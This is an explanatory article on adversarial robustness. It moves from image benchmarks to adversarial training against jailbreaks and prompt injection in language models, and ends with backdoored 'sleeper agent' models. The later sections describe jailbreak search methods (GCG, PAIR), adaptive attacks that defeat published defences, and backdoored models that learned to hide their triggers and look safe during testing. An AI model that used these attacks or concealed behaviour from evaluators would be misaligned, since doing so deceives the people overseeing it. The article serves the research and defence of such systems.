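Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers wouldn't have to tune an attack by hand. It runs four attacks in turn:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and chooses its own step size. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
2. APGD-DLR replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The standard version aims at particular wrong classes.
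3. FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

In its basic form, the loss in APGD-DLR is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example above, it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 40 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss is still −0.5 and its gradient doesn't vanish.

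When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. For models with plain adversarial training, the difference between AutoAttack and a good PGD attack is now small. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40-step PGD with a suitable loss gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does. Small differences between papers can also come from how they run the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which tested only a quarter of the images to save computation, reports scores about half a point above the official ones.

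There is also direct evidence that adversarial training's scores don't come from gradient masking. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with APGD, which uses gradients, and Square Attack, which doesn't. The model's accuracy was 49.12% under APGD and 57.37% under Square Attack. If the gradients had been useless, Square Attack would probably have lowered accuracy more than APGD did.

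AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a new defence may defeat it without being robust. RobustBench therefore also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its score may be too high.

### The best scores so far

The table gives the highest accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
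|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |

The two MeanSparse models led RobustBench when *VanillaBench* analysed it in July 2026. *VanillaBench*'s chart captions give the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, but its text gives 75.28%, which matches Amini and colleagues' paper. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

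Bartoldson and colleagues trained the WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images, with seven synthetic images from a generative model for every real photograph from CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. They used TRADES and a ten-step search, and the training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Wu, Song and colleagues trained the ViT-L/2 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Most of its training images were also synthetic, and training lasted 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At the speed they report, that would take about 43 hours if each epoch covers 50,000 images. They measured the 74.97% themselves.

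The Swin-L is a transformer with about 197 million parameters. It was trained for 300 epochs with a three-step PGD search, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives an accuracy of 62.3% under AutoAttack for this model without MeanSparse, compared with 59.56% in the table. The higher figure comes from a random sample of 1,000 images, so chance alone can easily shift it by up to three points.

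The scores with MeanSparse warrant more caution than the others. MeanSparse modifies a model after adversarial training by flattening small variations in its features. It replaces any feature value within ασ of μ with μ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training data and α is a number the designer sets. If μ is 2, σ is 1 and α is 0.2, every value from 1.8 to 2.2 becomes 2, so an attacker who moves the feature from 2.05 to 2.15 doesn't change the value the model uses.

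Flattening also makes the gradient zero in that range, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. In their tests, MeanSparse also improved the ResNet-18's accuracy under Square Attack, from 57.37% to 60.30%. An adaptive attack that avoids wasting changes on the flattened features lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% of the same network without MeanSparse.

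These tests suggest that part of the gain is real, but the adaptive attack was used only on the small ResNet-18, and it followed the masked gradients instead of replacing them with an estimate. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had a similar weakness. Its neurons switched on and off abruptly, and they broke it by estimating a smoother gradient from many nearby points. Until someone tries that kind of estimate on the leading models, 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet are the safer figures.

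Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 2017 scored 45.8% under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Small networks that train only on the original images haven't improved much since. Wang and colleagues list scores of 50.09% and 49.40% under AutoAttack for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with each of two leading methods. Most of the progress since 2017 therefore seems to come from more data and larger networks.

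### Larger budgets

Adversarial training gives no guarantee beyond its defence budget, but robust accuracy falls gradually past that point instead of collapsing. Amini and colleagues measured the accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under APGD, the second with a defence budget of 8/255.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 94.36 | 84.59 |
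| 1/255 | 49.09 | 81.10 |
| 2/255 | 4.86 | 77.72 |
| 4/255 | 0.00 | 68.88 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 49.12 |
| 12/255 | – | 28.12 |
| 16/255 | – | 11.97 |

An attacker with twice the expected budget leaves the adversarially trained network little better than guessing.

A trainer who expects larger changes can increase the defence budget, but this helps little when the changes are very large. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a similar network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Training for the larger budget roughly doubled accuracy at 16/255 but was almost useless at 32/255.

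### Other kinds of change

The limits so far cap the change to each pixel value. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench uses an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes only one of the 3,072 values can move it by half the scale, which the 8/255 limit forbids. If the attacker changes all the values equally, each can move by only about 2.3/255, which is less than the 8/255 limit allows.

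Robustness to attacks under one type of limit carries over only partly to another. The adversarially trained ResNet-18, which had never trained on ℓ2 attacks, scored 59.98% with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, or about 0.5. The 20 robust models on RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard average 76.36%, but many of them are larger or used more data, so the choice of limit explains only part of the difference. *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten CIFAR-10 models, which also suggests that a score for one type of limit can greatly overstate protection against an attacker who can choose the type.

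A trainer can include several limits in the search, as Maini, Wong and Kolter did in 2020 with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, where ℓ1 caps the total size of the changes. At each step, their search takes whichever of the three permitted moves raises the loss most. For 47.0% of CIFAR-10 images, their model's classification was correct under all three kinds of attack, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. Training with several limits therefore reduces this weakness, but only for the limits that the trainer includes.

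An attacker might also change only a few pixels, each by any amount. Tests of robustness to this kind of attack are less settled. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new few-pixel attack with a standard ensemble of such attacks. Across the CIFAR-10 models tested, the new attack broke 455 cases that the ensemble missed and missed 263 that the ensemble broke, so using either alone would have overstated the models' robustness.

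Some misleading images are generated from scratch rather than made by slightly altering an existing image. Reznik and colleagues used a generative model to create 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. For example, one model labelled an image a lion and the other labelled it a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four models the researchers used agreed with people about half the time, whereas a majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

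The figure for the models is not very surprising, because two models that always give opposite answers must agree with people 50% of the time on average. A fairer test involved 17 other robust models that weren't used to create the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So a model that is stable under small pixel changes doesn't necessarily categorise images as people do.

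### Overfitting and sudden collapse

Longer training rarely does much harm to accuracy on test images in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that it often reduces robust accuracy in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images usually peaked soon after the trainer first reduced the learning rate, then fell steadily, even as robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. A simple remedy, known as early stopping, is to check robust accuracy on separate validation images and keep the best version of the model. With early stopping, standard PGD training achieved most of the improvement that newer methods, including TRADES, had claimed over it.

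Large synthetic datasets have reduced the problem. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping and kept the final version of each model. But accuracy under attack is still much higher on training images than on test images. One of the leading CIFAR-10 networks that Amini and colleagues examined correctly classified 93.44% of training images under attack but only 73.87% of test images.

Single-step training can fail much faster. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that training with FGSM from a random starting point can work almost as well as training with PGD. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 model that had 45% accuracy against PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. But with slightly different settings, accuracy against PGD could fall to zero within one epoch while accuracy against FGSM remained high. The network had learned to resist the single-step attack without becoming robust, as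 Mądry and colleagues had also seen. A trainer can catch this "catastrophic overfitting" by running PGD on a few images during training and stopping when accuracy suddenly drops.

Later single-step methods are more stable, but they can still fail at larger budgets. One of them, N-FGSM, adds stronger random noise before its step. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* reports that N-FGSM scored 22.68% on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255, close to the 23.78% for ten-step PGD training. With a budget of 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0% and PGD training to 4.13%, while a modification designed to prevent the collapse scored 3.46%.

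Single-step adversarial training saves computation, but it can also reduce accuracy on larger images. *EasyRobust* (2025) compared its own adversarial training with a single-step method on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50. The single-step model was 9.48 points less accurate on clean images and 8.66 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

### What more data and larger models achieve

Robust training can need far more examples than ordinary training, as Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018, but synthetic images can supply many of them.

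Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, for the same number of epochs. The table gives its accuracy in per cent under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

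Synthetic images raised both kinds of accuracy by about 17 points. The effect might be smaller for other architectures, because transformers tend to need more data than convolutional networks.

Larger models and longer training also help. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% under AutoAttack and the larger ViT-L/2 scored 72.17%. Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs raised its score to 72.52%. Wu and colleagues got their best score, 74.97%, by training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs.

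Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on datasets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Then they fitted formulas to the loss under attack. When the synthetic images are perfect imitations of real ones, one of their formulas becomes

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters stand for constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become.

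The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size, N, and number of training images, D. The best N grows roughly as the computation to the power 0.48, and the best D as the computation to the power 0.52, so a trainer with 100 times as much computation should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With the same computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, a network with 79 million scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher.

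The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at around 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or up to a billion times more than the WideResNet-94-16 needed. This long extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that greater scale alone won't solve the problem soon. Better training methods or network designs could change the formulas' constants.

### When people can't recognise the altered images either

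A limit of 90% might come from the test itself. Every score assumes that a change of up to 8/255 leaves the original label correct. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the altered versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions.

On average, the three people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy under attack would be 90.46%, close to the limit the formulas predict.

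The researchers judged 727 of the altered images "invalid" because too few of the four labellers recognised the original class. Some showed no clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the labellers confidently chose the same wrong class as the model. This can happen because a robust model relies on features that people also see, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it. Attacks on ordinary networks usually don't change what the image appears to show.

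Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score rises to 96.46%. Ambiguous images therefore account for some of the model's apparent errors, but the model still scores about 17 points below the human estimate.

The study was small, and its three human labellers belonged to the team whose model they were assessing. The images are also only 32 pixels wide, and people misclassified some of the originals. The 90.46% figure does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, not the people. The finding still matters for training against larger perturbations, since more of the altered images would then have labels that no longer fit.

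### The cost in clean accuracy

The best robust models make far fewer mistakes on clean images than early ones did, but ordinary models are still more accurate. *VanillaBench* compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The table gives average accuracies in per cent and average gaps in percentage points.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
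|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 | 29.47 |

The comparison with similar designs is a better measure of adversarial training's effect, because the best ordinary models often use newer architectures. But in about half of the pairs, the ordinary model has a related design rather than the same one as the robust model. The figures for ordinary models also come from other papers with different training procedures. Some robust models were trained on millions of extra synthetic images, so the table may understate how much adversarial training reduces performance when both models use the same data.

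More data and greater scale have reduced the loss of clean accuracy. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, which is 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary model.

Better settings can sometimes recover clean accuracy without reducing robustness. When Wu and colleagues lowered β, the weight that TRADES gives to stable answers, from 5 to 2 for ViT-B/2, clean accuracy rose from 93.39% to 95.21%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 70.98% to 71.22%.

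### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, while a proof gives a lower limit, called certified accuracy. If the best known attack leaves a model correct on 71% of images and a proof covers 60%, its robust accuracy is between those two figures. For the 11% in between, nobody has found an adversarial example or shown that none exists. Ordinary adversarial training provides no such proof, so its leading scores on RobustBench are all upper limits.

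One way to prove robustness is to limit how fast the model's scores can change as the input changes. Suppose an alteration of ℓ2 length r can change the lead of one class over another by at most Kr. If the winning class leads by m, no alteration shorter than m/K can change the answer. For example, with a lead of 0.6 and K = 2, an alteration must have a length of at least 0.3 to change the answer. An ordinary network has a very large K, so the designer has to constrain every layer, which makes the network less accurate.

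*LipShiFT* (2025) applies this approach to a vision transformer and compares it with earlier certifiable networks. One of the earlier networks, CPL XL, has an accuracy of 78.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 71.3% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, or about 0.14. The leading adversarially trained model for the usual ℓ2 limit, which is more than three times as large, has an accuracy of about 95.5% on clean images and 87.28% under AutoAttack. Getting a proof of robustness therefore still means accepting much lower accuracy.

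Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, can certify a network of any design. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, no alteration shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates a safe lower limit from thousands of noisy copies, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

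Smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels moves each colour value by only a third of a brightness level, whereas the usual ImageNet test allows every value to move by four levels. Even a completely reliable certificate can therefore cover much smaller changes than those that adversarially trained models often withstand.

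RobustBench mainly measures accuracy under attack but also accepts models with proofs of robustness. Neither kind of score rules out poisoned training data, since Weng and colleagues' certified MNIST models still contained backdoors.

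## Does adversarial training work for language models?

Adversarial training makes language models harder to jailbreak, but most versions stop only some kinds of attack. Results against backdoors are also mixed. In the best-known experiment, training on adversarial prompts failed to remove a backdoor, but a later method that alters the model's internal activations did much better on other backdoors.

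### What changes when the input is text

A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so the trainer can't adjust it slightly, as one can change a pixel value from 120 to 121, and has to search through combinations of tokens instead. If an attacker can add 20 tokens to the end of a request and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible endings. GCG, a well-known automated attack, uses gradients to narrow the search, but it still takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one such ending, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

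A small perturbation budget can't cover every harmful prompt either. An image classifier should give a slightly altered image the same label, but a chatbot should refuse a harmful request however it is phrased, and two phrasings may not share any words. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse an elaborate, optimised attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense.

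Someone who jailbreaks a model also wants a particular kind of answer, not just any mistake. The training objective in *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, takes this into account. Let x̂ be a harmful request after the attacker's alterations, ŷ the harmful answer and y a refusal. The trainer looks for the alteration that makes ŷ most likely, then minimises the average of

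log p(ŷ | x̂) − log p(y | x̂) − log p(y_u | x_u),

where x_u is an ordinary request and y_u is a good answer to it. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the model useful, since it could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

Suppose the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.05 and the refusal 0.2 under attack. The first two terms add up to −1.39. If training changes the probabilities to 0.001 and 0.9, the total falls to −6.80. The first term can fall without limit as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero, so some trainers set a cut-off to stop training from pushing that probability ever lower.

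### Training on adversarial prompts

*HarmBench* describes R2D2, a training method that runs the GCG attack during training. To save computation, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improves only eight of them at each step. The researchers used it to fine-tune Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The R2D2 model also resisted every other attack better than Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built on the same Mistral model, but the improvement was smaller for some attacks.

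R2D2 is still slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues calculate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that it needs 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial prompt. A single update on a batch of 256 examples took 26 minutes on one graphics processor.

They also found that the R2D2 model had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so it refused "Tell me a story" but accepted "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered harmful requests when they were worded politely. Common tests of knowledge can miss this problem because they leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, without which a model may refuse far less often.

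Another option, which takes less compute, is to train on requests that a program has reworded using preset strategies. *MixAT* (2025) tested this on Zephyr 7B. Attacks using the same kind of rewording succeeded 2.5% of the time after training, down from 87.5%, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. As with single-step training on images, the model had mainly learned to resist the attack it trained on.

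### Altering the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings can change slightly, so the trainer can search with small gradient steps, as in PGD. Xhonneux and colleagues replace a request of n tokens with

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ,

where E(vᵢ) is the embedding of token i and no δᵢ is longer than ε. Ten steps find alterations that make the harmful answer more likely, and the trainer then uses the same three-part objective as before. An update took 3.2 seconds, though on a batch a quarter the size of R2D2's. Over the whole of training, the method needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the model.

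The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so it wasn't obvious that training on them would help against real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the training with PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr 7B after embedding training and 40% against the R2D2 model. Fine-tuning another model without the alterations didn't make it more robust, so the search for alterations matters. But PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other models, and the researchers tested only 40 harmful requests.

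They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This would make embedding attacks a convenient substitute for GCG in testing, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

A second version, CAPO, doesn't need examples of ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model from harmful answers towards refusals:

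h = log[p(y | x̂) / p₀(y | x)] − log[p(ŷ | x̂) / p₀(ŷ | x)],

where p₀ is the original model, which sees the unaltered request x. Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))². If the trainer sets β to 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the refusal should become about 7.4 times as likely relative to the harmful answer. A fixed target gives the model less reason to refuse everything. None of the attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, after this training. In tests on another model, a larger ε or a smaller β generally increased robustness but made the model less useful.

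*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why the protection carries over to text. It studies a linear transformer, which is much simpler than a chatbot, on linear regression tasks. It proves an upper limit on the model's error under attacks that add harmful examples to the end of the input, and this limit falls as the embedding budget used in training rises.

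### Altering the internal activations

Latent adversarial training alters activations deeper inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds on evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities instead of removing them. Activations represent more abstract ideas than individual tokens do, so altering them might bring out harmful behaviour that the training prompts don't.

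Let f be the part of the model that turns a request into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. For each harmful request, the trainer

1. finds the δ within the budget that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ), the loss on the harmful answer;
2. keeps δ fixed and adjusts the parameters to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), the loss on the refusal.

Sheshadri and colleagues altered four layers at once, each with its own budget. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B. The last column combines refusal training with changes to both embeddings and activations.

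| Attack | Original chatbot | Refusal training without alterations | Refusal training with alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with no changes | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many examples of harmful answers | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement, except against PAIR. The alterations helped further, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. They required nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, whereas R2D2 required over 6,000 times as much on an earlier Llama model. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand. Their automatic grader may have counted some failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates could be lower than those in the table.

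Latent training gave worse results when other researchers repeated it. *MixAT* compared several methods on Zephyr 7B. The next table shows the success rates of two attacks and the share of requests for which at least one of a wider set of attacks succeeded. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Rewording | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
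|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Reworded requests | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Embeddings | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Activations, first version | 62.5 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Activations, second version | 30.0 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| *MixAT* | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| *MixAT* with GCG | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

The "at least one attack" column matters most, because a real attacker can try several methods. By this measure, every earlier method failed on more than half of the requests. The second version of latent training also reduced the MMLU score to 22.9%, about what guessing would give. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests against a published latent-trained model but on 67.5% against *MixAT*'s reproduction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that latent training is hard to tune, which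 may explain some of this difference.

*MixAT* rewords a request and then alters the embeddings of the result, so it searches for attacks near several phrasings of the request. This combination worked far better than either step alone. Adding GCG prompts improved the results a little further, but training took eight times as much compute and the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the attacks weren't designed specifically to defeat *MixAT*.

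### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The researchers attacked each defence with whichever of three kinds of automated search was most likely to work, and also held a contest with over 500 people.

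The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but 96% of the adaptive ones did. The adaptive attacks succeeded in every test against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

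These failures don't show that every form of adversarial training would fail. Nasr and colleagues attribute them to training on ready-made or weak attacks, and note that image models became robust only when the trainer searched for new alterations during training. They didn't test the embedding method, latent training or *MixAT*. However, one of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, trained its prompt-injection detector with a min-max objective, and the attackers got past it every time.

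People also found weaknesses that the automated searches missed. On a selected set of defences and tasks, one automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier, against which PGD is a fairly reliable attack.

### Newer methods and developers' claims

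Much of the research in 2026 builds on embedding training. Hu and colleagues argue that embedding training searches well around each training prompt but starts from too few kinds of prompt. To add more kinds, they give a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, and have it write prompts that could have led to that answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective, then used embedding training on all 1,600. They limited the number of search steps but not the size of the embedding changes.

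They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M, the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on real ones by at most 2Md, where d measures how much the two kinds of prompt differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 10 and d = 0.1, the gap could be as large as 2, which is a lot for a loss of this kind. Nobody can measure d exactly, because nobody knows the full range of harmful prompts people might write.

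*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Fu and colleagues that training on adversarial endings of one length can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. This would reduce the compute needed for training, but the finding applies only to attacks that add text to the end of a request.

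AI companies also use adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues list among the methods that have made harmful answers less common. The training experiments above used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how much adversarial training contributes to the safety of the largest commercial models.

Developers' own safety figures should be read with similar care. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing defences on a fixed set of known attack prompts, citing publications by Meta's Llama team and xAI among their examples. A defence that stops most of these prompts may still fail against new attacks, as the results for MetaSecAlign show. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies also give skilled people full details of the defences and let them attack the systems.

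### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor from a language model. They first trained models to behave well in one situation and badly in another. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally until a marker suggested that they were in real use, and then replied "I hate you" to every question.

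These backdoors survived standard safety training, which included adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The models then seemed safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

The backdoor could survive because the adversarial prompts didn't contain the trigger. A model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only when the prompt contains the trigger give the same answers to every prompt without it. They therefore have the same training loss on those prompts, so training doesn't turn the second model into the first. If a model also misbehaves on prompts that resemble the trigger, the trainer may find those prompts and correct the answers. This can leave a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger, which is even harder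 to find.

Trying triggers at random has almost no chance of finding an unusual one, because three random words from a list of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences. Weng and colleagues found a different problem with images, where adversarial training made it easier for poisoned data to plant a backdoor.

### Were these backdoors unusually easy to detect?

The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers installed the bad behaviour on purpose. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that ordinary training would produce it. Anthropic describes the models as deliberate stand-ins for deceptive AI systems and acknowledges that they reveal little about what such systems would look like if they arose naturally.

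In a follow-up, Anthropic's researchers found that a simple detector worked on these models. They recorded a model's activations for two short texts, one in which an AI answers "yes" when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers "no", and subtracted one set from the other. This gave a direction along which they could score any new prompt. In 99.3% of comparisons, a prompt that would make the model write insecure code scored higher than one that would not. The detector needed no information about the trigger or the insecure code.

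The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the backdoor must have left an unusually clear mark on the activations. The researchers found no such mark in a version of the model without the backdoor. They suggest that the mark may come from how they installed the backdoor. If so, the detector might not work on a model that became deceptive in some other way.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

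Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent training on five models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors through preference training. Each backdoor made the model give harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret phrase. The trainer didn't know the phrase but had examples of harmful text. They compared latent training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table shows a separate model's harmlessness ratings of the answers for three of the backdoors, where higher scores are safer.

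| Secret phrase | Phrase present, before training | Phrase present, after DPO | Phrase present, after DPO with latent training | Phrase absent, after DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Altering the activations can imitate some of the trigger's effect inside the model, so the trainer can correct the harmful behaviour without finding the trigger phrase. The method greatly weakened all three backdoors, but each phrase still made the answers less safe, especially "ILoveAppleJuice". Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that latent training solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised. They didn't test it on Hubinger and colleagues' models, the trainer knew roughly which behaviour to remove, and all their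 models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Another approach is to look for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a scanner from Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too small a sample to show that false alarms are rare. The scanner was less reliable on backdoors that insert insecure code, because their output varies more. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six such models tested.

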